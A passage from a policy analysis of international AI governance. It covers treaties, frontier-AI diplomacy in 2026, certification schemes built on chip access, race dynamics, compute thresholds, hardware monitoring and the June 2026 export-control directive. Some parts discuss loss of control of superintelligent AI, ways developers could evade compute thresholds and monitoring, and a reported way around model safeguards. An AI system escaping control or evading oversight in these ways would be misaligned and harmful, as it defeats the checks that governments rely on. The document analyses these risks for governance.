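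The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code for organisations that develop advanced AI, is a weaker candidate. It has wide diplomatic support, and the United Arab Emirates joined 49 other countries in a group of its supporters in 2024, according to The National. But the code is not among the three inspirations the Californian committee named. Pasqua traces the transparency and accountability rules in the EU AI Act instead to 2019 ethics guidelines, written by an expert group the EU set up. That is not international-first, because the soft law became binding within the jurisdiction that produced it.

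### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention is the only treaty among these texts. The Council, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted it on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU, but not China.

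Only the EU has ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention can take effect no sooner than three months after five parties, including three members of the Council, have ratified it, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*.

Because the EU is not a member of the Council, at least three of the four ratifications the convention still needs must come from members. Even if all four came in December 2026, the convention could not enter into force or bind anyone before April 2027.

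In practice, the EU is closer to having regulated domestically first. The convention's text is four weeks older than the AI Act, but the Act did not result from it. European governments negotiated the two in parallel. When the EU ratified the convention, it declared that it would apply it to private companies through the existing AI Act.

Switzerland is the clearest case of a country that plans to legislate because of the convention. The convention already existed, and Switzerland had no general AI law, when its government decided in February 2025 to draft one. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* presents the bill as a way to implement the convention. The rules will cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Artificial intelligence*.

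But there is no Swiss law yet. The government first planned to consult the public on a draft by the end of 2026, and now plans to do so in spring 2027. It also wants to implement part of the convention through voluntary measures, such as industry pledges and codes of ethics, which an advisory board discussed in February 2026, according to the Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026).

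Even a finished Swiss law might include little about frontier AI. Homburger's *Swiss AI regulation* explains that the convention contains no specific prohibitions and leaves each state to assess whether it needs further regulation. The convention also gives states more flexibility over private companies, which develop the frontier models. A state can apply the convention's obligations to them directly, as Norway has said it will, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine has chosen to do. A country could therefore join without limiting how anyone trains a model.

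### Diplomacy since September 2026

Several governments now want rules aimed at frontier AI itself. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* at the United Nations. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries signed it, along with the president of the European Commission. They want companies to test models before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

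The signatories propose that UN members consider a new international body that could set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI reaches agreed levels of capability. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency.

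On 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that governments should explore a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. A framework convention sets out principles and institutions, as the UN's climate convention does. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) says the Turkish president made a similar appeal. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability* reports that by 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to start negotiations. These legislators are asking for a treaty without waiting for their parliaments to act first, but they are far too few to show that those parliaments would approve one.

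If such a convention required testing before release, it would come before domestic regulation for some of its supporters but not others. Australia signed the September call and, at least when Pasqua wrote, had no AI-specific law. Germany and the Netherlands signed it when the EU AI Act was already law.

The United States and China have agreed on much less. After a summit in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, using President Trump's preferred term for AI. The two sides were due to meet by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

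In November, Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA. Without a text, it is hard to know whether "involved" means that a person chooses each target or only approves a plan, or what a matching domestic rule would have to contain.

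Canada joined a French-led declaration the same month. Its supporters include Japan, Norway and the Netherlands, as well as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. They intend to develop a common framework for managing risk, a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, and early warnings about serious cyber and control incidents. The declaration is voluntary, and the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau told Global News that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Japan endorsed this declaration but had stayed out of the September call, which supported mandatory testing.

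The United States did sign one multilateral text that month, the San Francisco Declaration, with the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries. Its signatories promise to protect the technology, infrastructure and supply chains behind AI, but not to limit what their own companies build.

The General Assembly has scheduled an informal session on AI for 15 December 2026, to build support for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. Ministers will then meet in Geneva on 21 and 22 June, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an* reports that the Swiss government said in November it was willing to accept parliamentary motions that would have it seek minimum standards for extreme AI risks at the Geneva meeting, though the lower house has yet to vote on them.

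None of the declarations, dialogues and understandings since September is legally binding. The binding rules that affect frontier AI are domestic ones, such as the EU AI Act, California's law and China's regulations.

Some of the international texts call for domestic law. Once the convention is in force, it will require its parties to adopt or maintain suitable measures. To make testing mandatory, the September call would need national legislation or regulators with the power to act without it. Supporters of the French-led declaration say governments need legal frameworks that give companies certainty and protect citizens from large-scale damage. The announced terms of the US-China dialogue and incident channel do not call for domestic law.

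### Washington's voluntary approach

The US government has relied mainly on voluntary measures at home too. Under Executive Order 14409, companies can join a voluntary federal process for frontier models. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. By mid-October the White House and leading AI companies had also released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) describes it as a path toward self-regulation.

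Some US government action on AI is mandatory. In June 2026 a government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after someone reported a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. This supports MacCarthy's view that the executive branch already has considerable power over American models. But the directive applied to one company and did not set a general rule that another government could read and match.

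Members of both parties have proposed mandatory rules, including independent audits, incident reports, testing before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems. The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act are two of the competing bills. Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review the largest developers. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of catastrophe. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, possibly including parts of the laws it borrows from.

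The November elections have not yet produced a federal law. In late November, Tam still described all the mandatory measures as proposals. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, wrote after the elections that Congress must pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that this "can’t wait until 2027". Any bill not passed before the new Congress convenes in January will have to start again.

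## Would states accept an AI rule they had not first adopted at home?

Whether a government would want an international AI rule depends largely on four of the seven conditions: a leading state already has a rule, staying out would put a state at a disadvantage, industry supports the rule, and a rival could not gain a decisive advantage by cheating. It also depends on how strict the rule is. A modest rule would require developers to test models before release, publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, while a strict one would limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model.

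### Laws that could serve as a model

For Basel and FATF, American law gave negotiators a starting point. It also put American banks at a disadvantage, so the United States had a reason to press other countries to adopt similar rules.

American state laws on AI are only a partial substitute for a national law. Negotiators could borrow definitions, reporting deadlines and penalties from California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. But SB 53 lets developers write their own frameworks, so it places little burden on them, and no state can negotiate a treaty or control exports. A company that finds a state law burdensome can also ask Congress to override it, which is easier than getting other countries to adopt it.

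The EU AI Act is a better candidate because it binds companies across a large market. Apple, Google and others followed the EU's data protection regulation to keep their access to Europe, and it influenced company policies or laws in at least 120 countries (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023, *International Governance of Civilian AI*). The AI Act could spread in the same way for products sold in Europe. But virtually all the major AI companies are American, Chinese or British (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*). The EU can keep an American model off its market, but it can't stop the developer from training the model or using it in the United States.

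China already regulates its AI companies, so it could probably put an international rule into force quickly. But its current rules mainly reflect national priorities, and the United States is unlikely to copy rules from its main rival. If the United States eventually writes very different ones, the two countries could end up divided, as the United States and the EU have been over genetically modified crops.

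Trager and colleagues based their proposal on the expectation that leading states would regulate first. In 2023 they thought national licensing and liability systems would probably emerge in the coming years. They suggested requiring a licence to develop any model trained with more than, for example, 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is a hundredth of the threshold in SB 53, which does not require a licence for models of any size.

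They did leave some room for the opposite order. They wanted a global summit to start the process. Governments would agree on the structure of a new organisation within six months and work out the standards separately. The organisation could also monitor companies for countries that have no capable regulator. This partly answers the premise that a state cannot promise what it has no regulator to deliver, although the state would still have to punish companies that broke the rules.

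Existing AI laws are probably enough of a model for a modest international rule. The United States had not finished a risk-weighted capital rule when it negotiated Basel I, and California and the EU have already gone further than that on AI safety frameworks. But negotiators seeking a limit on AI training would have no law in any leading state to copy.

### How certification would work

FATF is a popular model for AI institutions. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe an organisation that would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. They leave open how to persuade states to take part. Trager and colleagues propose doing it through trade:

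1. States create an International AI Organization, which writes minimum standards with national regulators.
2. The standards require each country to license frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres. A data centre may not sell computing power to an unlicensed company.
3. The organisation checks whether a country has adopted the standards in law and can enforce them. It then certifies the country, not individual companies.
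4. Certified countries refuse to import AI products if any part of the supply chain is in an uncertified country.
5. They also refuse to export chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.
6. A country must write both bans into its own law to be certified.

The last step is optional in the proposal, but it addresses a common weakness of international agreements. Punishing a country that breaks the rules is burdensome, so each government would prefer that another did it. If the bans are already in national law, they apply unless a government acts to lift them, and doing so risks its own certification.

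The pressure to join would grow as more countries joined. Suppose a country's AI companies earn $1 billion a year abroad, and regulating them to the international standard would cost the country $400 million a year. If certified countries buy 30 per cent of those exports, staying out would lose the country $300 million a year in sales, which is less than the cost of joining. If they buy 90 per cent, staying out would lose it $900 million.

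Aviation already works somewhat like this. The US aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines if its government does not meet international safety standards. The design would also put trade pressure on members that never pass the required laws, which the Chemical Weapons Convention does not do.

Import restrictions would be harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. A customs officer can see where a plane comes from, but not which model a foreign company used to design a product or answer its customers. Trager and colleagues accept that controls on software need more development. They also warn that if one important market left the arrangement, others might follow.

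### Using chips as leverage

Chips are easier to stop at a border than software. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes using access to chips to hold member states to their commitments on domestic regulation and benefit-sharing. An intergovernmental body would set standards like those of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), and its own experts and other members would review each country. A country that did not comply could be expelled and lose access to the most advanced chips and models.

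The United States and its democratic allies could make that threat because, by O'Keefe's figures, they contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a type of machine needed to produce them.

Benefit-sharing, such as cash or cheap access to models, would compensate countries for accepting the rules. O'Keefe warns that a country might take the shared chips or models and then leave the agreement. The assistance would have to be generous enough to attract members but hard to use once a country broke its promises.

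The Biden administration tried a simpler kind of conditional access. Its AI diffusion rule of January 2025 divided the world into three groups for chip exports, with almost no restrictions on a few close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A country's group depended largely on its relations with Washington, not on its AI laws. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, two days before it was due to take effect, saying it would have stifled American innovation. Turkel, writing for the Hudson Institute, reports that the chip industry's association and other critics thought the rule unrealistic and unenforceable. He argues that export controls should constrain adversaries, not allies.

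### Where the pressure would work

Follower states would feel this pressure most. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, for example, want large data centres, and the think tank CNAS (2025) advised Washington to keep building them with both countries but attach security safeguards. A government that accepts security conditions to get chips might also accept a safety law as a condition.

Military protection could matter too. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that smaller countries accepted limits on nuclear weapons partly because they relied on major powers for their security. If they had armed themselves, their neighbours might have done the same, leaving everyone less safe.

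It is much harder to see who could put such pressure on the United States. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea each control part of the chip supply chain, but they are American partners, and chip companies depend on American design software. The EU could refuse American AI products, but European businesses would then lose access to many of the best models. Other governments faced a similar choice over the global minimum tax, and they exempted American companies.

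Access to advanced chips is much of what an agreement could threaten to withhold from China, but the United States already restricts that access whether or not China accepts a safety rule. China would therefore lose less by staying out. Washington could instead offer to relax the restrictions as a reward for joining, but many American politicians would oppose this.

Some buyers also evade the restrictions. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite a suspected smuggling scheme in Singapore and a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. China is also trying to build its own chip industry. If it succeeds, it could supply other countries that refused to join.

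Using chip controls against China may also make it less willing to cooperate. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American efforts to slow Chinese AI have hindered progress towards an international safety framework. Controls that could bring smaller countries into an agreement might therefore keep out China, one of the two countries it most needs.

The United States and China could jointly put pressure on other countries. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests building a regime around a US-China agreement, with each country bringing in its allies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes denying AI chips and the means of making them to countries that do not join. This pressure could help an AI rule spread once the United States and China had agreed on it, but it gives them little reason to agree in the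 first place.

### What companies have asked for

Some leading developers called for rules in 2026. Amodei asked governments to coordinate on the pace of development, and Anthropic drafted a federal law that would require outside evaluations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all supported the French-led declaration.

People who work at AI companies have also helped design international institutions. Staff from Google DeepMind and OpenAI helped write Ho and colleagues' paper, and two of Trager's co-authors worked at Microsoft, although Trager's report did not necessarily represent their employers' views. O'Keefe had previously worked at OpenAI.

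Frontier AI companies have some of the same reasons to want a common rule that American banks had in the 1980s. A developer that delays a model for safety testing may lose customers to one that does not. If it thinks the testing is necessary, it is better off under a rule that also delays its competitors, including foreign ones.

Other companies disagree. In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The French developer Mistral had earlier lobbied European regulators to relax their rules on general-purpose AI.

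Chip makers have their own reasons to object. A common rule might leave developers in the same position relative to one another, but chip makers lose customers whenever a country is cut off from their chips. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect these companies to press for weaker controls, especially once the danger seems to have passed. Soon after the Cold War ended, the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced the Western embargo on strategic exports.

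Support for regulation in general can also disappear when legislators propose a specific rule. California dropped independent audits from SB 53 after industry objected. Rendall and colleagues add that technology companies do much of the lobbying behind the idea of a race with China. The industry therefore supplies arguments against an international rule as well as some of the calls for one.

AI companies are about as divided as banks were over Basel I, but that should not prevent a modest rule. FATF's standards spread even though most banks opposed them. A limit on training would be harder to adopt because it would restrict AI companies' main activity. Amodei's call for governments to coordinate on the pace of development comes closest to supporting such a limit, but he did not tie it to a specific cap.

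### Limits on powerful military technology

A country that followed the Basel accords while others cheated might lose some banking business. Falling behind in AI could be much worse. Some people believe the first country to build AI as capable as humans could dominate the world, and leaders who share that belief will be very reluctant to accept a limit that a rival might secretly break.

Emery-Xu and colleagues looked for a precedent in a list of arms control treaties going back to the mid-nineteenth century. They found no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no military substitute. Three treaties that might look like exceptions illustrate their reasoning:

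- The Biological Weapons Convention banned weapons that could harm the side using them, and the major powers had nuclear weapons instead. British analysts thought biological weapons would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of the hydrogen bomb.
- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned putting nuclear weapons in space, which the superpowers had largely given up on already. It limited deployment, which is easier to see and reverse than development.
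- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences that would not have changed the strategic balance at the time. The United States withdrew once such defences began to look workable.

The Chemical Weapons Convention seems to fit the pattern too, since the United States was already planning to destroy much of its stockpile. AI probably has no comparable substitute because, as Dodge and Hochberg put it, the best answer to a sophisticated AI is a better one.

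The finding is strong evidence that a strict AI treaty would be unusual, but weaker evidence that it is impossible. Few technologies have been powerful enough to meet the test, so there are few chances to find an exception. Exceptions are also easy to dismiss, because when governments ban a weapon, one can usually say afterwards that it was not very useful or that they had an alternative.

The AI Frontiers article *America First Meets Safety First* offers a more hopeful comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union competed in both nuclear weapons and nuclear energy but still signed arms control agreements that benefited both. But Emery-Xu and colleagues can explain these agreements. Once each side could retaliate after a nuclear attack, an extra warhead added little military power, so both sides gave up little by limiting the number. AI would also become easier to limit if further progress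 stopped adding much military power, but nobody knows whether that will happen.

They leave open the possibility of international control of AI. Treaties that stop other countries from acquiring a technology have a much better record than treaties that limit the leading powers, so they think a treaty of the first kind may be a necessary foundation. They also expect limits to be easier while companies do most of the research and before one country has a long lead. Trager and colleagues' proposal avoids some of the difficulty by covering only civilian AI, though the same model can often serve both civilian and military purposes.

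### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg think Washington should not even try to reach an agreement with China. They argue that China would sign and then cheat, while American courts and agencies would make American companies comply. China is also behind in advanced models and chips, so a rule that slowed everyone would help it catch up. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny chips to its adversaries. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the middle section of their article, and that they edited it.)

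Concern about cheating is reasonable, as the Soviet biological weapons programme shows. But the United States does not always keep its commitments either. It did not put Basel II into practice before the financial crisis, it exempted its own companies from ownership reporting, and Congress let the president refuse chemical weapons inspections. Only the last of these involved a treaty, so the record does not show that the United States would ignore a binding AI agreement, but it does weaken the contrast with China.

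They cite smuggling to show that an arms control agreement would be unenforceable, but this evidence also weakens their own alternative of denying China chips, which depends on stopping the same smugglers. They think tighter controls could preserve the American advantage for up to ten years. If so, similar controls could help enforce an agreement.

### What Washington and Beijing say

The American government's statements in autumn 2026 were closer to Dodge and Hochberg's view than to Amodei's. In September, President Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. He also said that a smart president was all it took to keep AI in check, according to a New York Times report cited by Rendall and colleagues. But his government agreed to a dialogue on AI with China that same month, so he evidently doesn't think competition rules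 out every kind of cooperation.

China speaks more favourably of international rules. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would reportedly be based in Shanghai. Dodge and Hochberg see this as an attempt to write the rules to China's advantage. Neither the dialogue nor the planned incident channel commits either country to limiting training.

### Whether a shared danger changes the incentives

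Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race between China and the United States could end in a way neither wants. A country might lose to its rival, start a war, or lose control of its own AI, and a superintelligent system that escaped control could threaten people everywhere. A race makes loss of control more likely because it leaves less time for safety research and rewards developers who take fewer precautions. If that is right, both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a race.

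A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could change a government's choice. Suppose winning the race is worth 10 to a country, losing it is worth −10, and losing control of AI is worth −90 to each country. The risk of losing control is 15 per cent if one country races and 20 per cent if both do. If both race, they are equally likely to win. The table gives the average result for the United States.

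| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 0 | −22 |
| The United States races | −5 | −18 |

The United States does better by matching China, whether China holds back or races. An agreement could therefore last as long as each side believed the other was keeping it.

If leaders think the risk is only 5 per cent when one country races and 7 per cent when both do, the United States gets a payoff of 5 from racing alone. If China races, the United States gets −6.3 by racing too and −14 by holding back. It therefore does better by racing whatever China does, even though both countries would be better off if neither raced. An agreement would then need penalties, and it is hard to find anyone who could impose them on either country.

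The reply therefore depends on what leaders believe. Rendall and colleagues admit that politicians who have never seen a superintelligent system are likely to dismiss the danger as science fiction, and say the Trump administration has shown little concern about the danger. Leaders who believe the danger is real might still race. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that officials could tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" if they thought the alternative was falling behind a rival.

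Some people treat the danger as a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would use its lead that way. They prefer joint safety research, which might succeed even if the two countries could not agree on limits, because whoever built superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to control it.

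Rivalry between the United States and China should not prevent a modest rule, such as one requiring states to report AI incidents. If China failed to report an incident, the United States would lose little by having reported its own, and it could stop reporting once it found out. A strict rule would require both governments to fear losing control of AI more than losing the race to develop it, and neither has yet acted as though it does.

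A national limit on training would put the United States in the worst position in the table, holding back while China remained free to race. An agreement that bound both countries at once would avoid that. Rivalry is therefore a reason to agree on a strict rule internationally before adopting it at home, provided each side could find out in time whether the other was cheating.

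## Could an AI rule be written, checked and enacted in time?

The United States and China could rely on each other to obey a strict AI rule only if they agreed on what to measure and could check compliance. They would also need officials with the power to apply the rule, and would need to have all this in place before changes in AI made it outdated.

### What an AI rule could measure

Bank regulators and chemical weapons inspectors mostly check things they can count or identify. An examiner who knows a bank's capital and risk-weighted assets can calculate whether it meets the 8 per cent minimum. An inspector can test a sample for a chemical on the Convention's lists. Two competent people with the same facts will usually reach the same answer, although banks have exploited loose definitions of capital.

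For AI, the closest equivalent is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More compute tends to produce a more capable model. A government can also ask about compute before training starts. By contrast, as Belfield points out, people often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained or even released.

South Korea's AI law, a Chinese standards framework and a bipartisan American draft bill all use thresholds near 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviewed treaty proposals and found that they generally set lower thresholds. The table also includes a bill to pause advanced AI development in the United States, described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for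 AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

| Law or proposal | Threshold (operations) | Status | Effect above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | In force | Duties on safety frameworks and incidents |
| President Biden's Executive Order 14110 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Revoked in January 2025 | Reports to the government |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | In force | Duties to assess and reduce risk |
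| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | 10<sup>25</sup> | In committee | Pause until safety rules exist |
| Trager and colleagues' certification scheme | 10<sup>24</sup> | Proposal | Licence |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement | 10<sup>24</sup> | Proposal | Ban |
| Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty | 10<sup>21</sup> | Proposal | Cap |

The highest threshold is 100,000 times the lowest, largely because the thresholds serve different purposes. California wants to identify and monitor a few leading developers, while the strictest proposals would stop developers from building more powerful models. GPT-4, from 2023, used about twenty times as much compute as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would allow.

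Negotiators would also have to decide which compute to count. Researchers disagree about whether to include only the compute used for initial training or also what is used to improve the model later and to run it. A developer could exploit a narrow definition, much as banks exploited generous definitions of capital.

### What each measure would miss

A developer can build a very capable model without crossing a compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (Samar Ansari, 2026) describes four ways that other researchers have identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding an existing model, and using more compute during inference, when a model answers a question.

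The EU AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary approach all base their thresholds on training compute and ignore inference. Ansari suggests that a model trained with only 10<sup>24</sup> operations might, by making many attempts or reasoning for longer, solve a problem that a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> can solve in one attempt. The model trained with less compute could do the same harm, but it would fall far below the EU's and California's thresholds.

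Capability tests come closer to measuring the danger, but their results are harder to interpret. Rewording a question can change a model's score considerably, and nobody can anticipate every way a model might cause harm. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, has said that such tests cannot certify a model as safe.

The researcher Luca Righetti adds that we can learn more from a bad score than from a good one. A model that cannot answer difficult biology questions probably can't help an amateur make a biological weapon, but one that answers them well may not be able to help either, because making a weapon also takes laboratory skill. He suggests designing tests that would persuade policymakers to act, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make such a weapon. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to show that their models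 are safe. That would settle what happens when the evidence is unclear, though governments could still disagree about how much proof is enough.

Secrecy would make an international capability test harder still. In his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. Secret tests are harder to cheat, but a Chinese official could hardly confirm that an American model had passed one without knowing its contents and pass mark.

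Required procedures are the easiest of the three to check. Anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework, and a regulator can ask for the records of its tests. But a company can follow every step and still release a dangerous model, especially if it writes the framework itself. A rule that requires incident reports also depends on companies admitting to incidents that outsiders may never otherwise hear about.

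The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem by combining a broad ban with lists that inspectors use to decide where to look. A modest AI rule could likewise use a compute threshold to determine which developers must follow the procedures and take the tests. A developer just below the threshold would escape these duties, but the threshold would not have to measure danger exactly. The threshold matters much more in a strict rule that bans training above a certain amount of compute, because it determines what is legal.

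### What outsiders could check today

Regulators mostly have to rely on developers' own reports of how much compute they use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, Britain and the United States under Biden's order all lacked an independent way to confirm the figures.

The paper rates twenty ways of using hardware to monitor AI, from those that work now to those that exist only as ideas. Cloud companies' billing records already show which chips a customer used and for how long. Software that analyses power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. But that result comes from customers who were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who are.

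These methods work best when one company can see the whole training run. Suppose a developer splits a run of 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations evenly between two cloud companies. The total is above California's threshold, but each company sees only 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is below it. Regulators would need to combine both companies' records, and a treaty would have to make that possible across borders.

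Power meters and infrared images can reveal a large data centre that a government has not declared, but not whether its chips are training a model or simulating the climate. Belfield describes another option, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't reply in time may be busy with an unreported training run.

A tamper-resistant counter on each chip would be more useful for enforcing a cap. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and an owner could interfere with them. Nobody has a working prototype of a secure version. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one and another four years to get it into enough data centres, or five and a half to eight years in total. By then, chip production may have spread to more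 countries, which would make it harder to require the counter everywhere.

Ansari thinks a secure counter can be breakable as long as it shows that someone has tampered with it, which is the standard nuclear inspectors use. This standard makes the engineering easier, but it does not give negotiators a counter they could rely on in 2026.

Governments could send inspectors in the meantime. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would at first give them continuous physical access to AI chips. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than about 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. If each chip performed 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about four years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the level at which the draft bans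 a training run. They would need only about two weeks to perform 10<sup>22</sup>, the level above which a run requires approval.

A strict agreement therefore does not have to wait for new chips, but without them it would be very intrusive. The US Congress restricted inspections of ordinary chemical plants, and it would probably worry even more about foreign inspectors in the country's most valuable data centres.

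Companies already have more of the tools for monitoring inference. In a later paper, Ansari rates twenty methods and finds that major providers already use the technology behind fifteen of them. But none is adequate if a highly capable state runs the model and wants to deceive inspectors. The same limits apply to models that people download and run on their own machines. Ansari made most of these judgements alone. A second rater checked seven, agreed on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

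Outsiders could therefore check a modest rule fairly well where developers and cloud companies cooperate, but they could not yet confirm through remote monitoring alone that the American or Chinese government was obeying a cap.

### Who could apply a standard without a new law

American regulators could put the Basel accords into effect because Congress had already given them power over bank capital. No country has given officials equally broad power over frontier AI, but some officials could apply parts of an international standard now.

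The EU has the clearest route to enacting such a rule. The AI Act lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, revise the compute threshold. Developers above that threshold must already assess risks and report serious incidents. If governments agreed on a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, European officials could probably adopt it without a new law. A cap on training would probably require new legislation, because the Act regulates very large models but does not ban them.

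China has relied heavily on administrative measures. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) mentions interim measures on generative AI, rules for labelling AI-generated content and a national AI safety framework. Regulators could probably introduce an international testing standard in a similar way. A cap on the country's leading AI companies would presumably need the Communist Party leadership's approval, whatever the regulators' formal powers.

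In the United States, the June order has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then let the government examine these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The process is voluntary, and the order says its provisions on frontier models do not authorise a mandatory licensing system.

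Biden used an executive order to require reports from AI developers, and let the commerce secretary revise the compute threshold for reporting. Trump could change the order without asking Congress. An American president could perhaps apply a modest international reporting rule in the same way. But Biden's order lasted only from October 2023 to January 2025, so other countries would have good reason to doubt that a similar one would survive the next election.

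### The directive of June 2026

The US government can act faster and more forcefully under export control law, which it used to bar foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, and the company disabled both models within hours.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect without the usual public notice and comment. According to Just Security, the department has regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the June letter the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

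Officials and Anthropic disagreed about whether the danger justified the directive. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the technique had revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

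Officials had no agreed test that might have helped to settle this. The June order had given them 60 days to choose a threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities, but the letter came after only ten. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim objecting that the directive was "not based on any formal testing process or agreed-upon thresholds". The letter named only Anthropic's models, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict others with similar capabilities.

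The legal basis was also doubtful. Rozenshtein thought it plausible, but he was writing before Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a regulation on military intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied to foreigners from every country. The letter also treated using a model as an export, although users receive answers, not the model itself, and the department had said that cloud computing was a service outside these rules.

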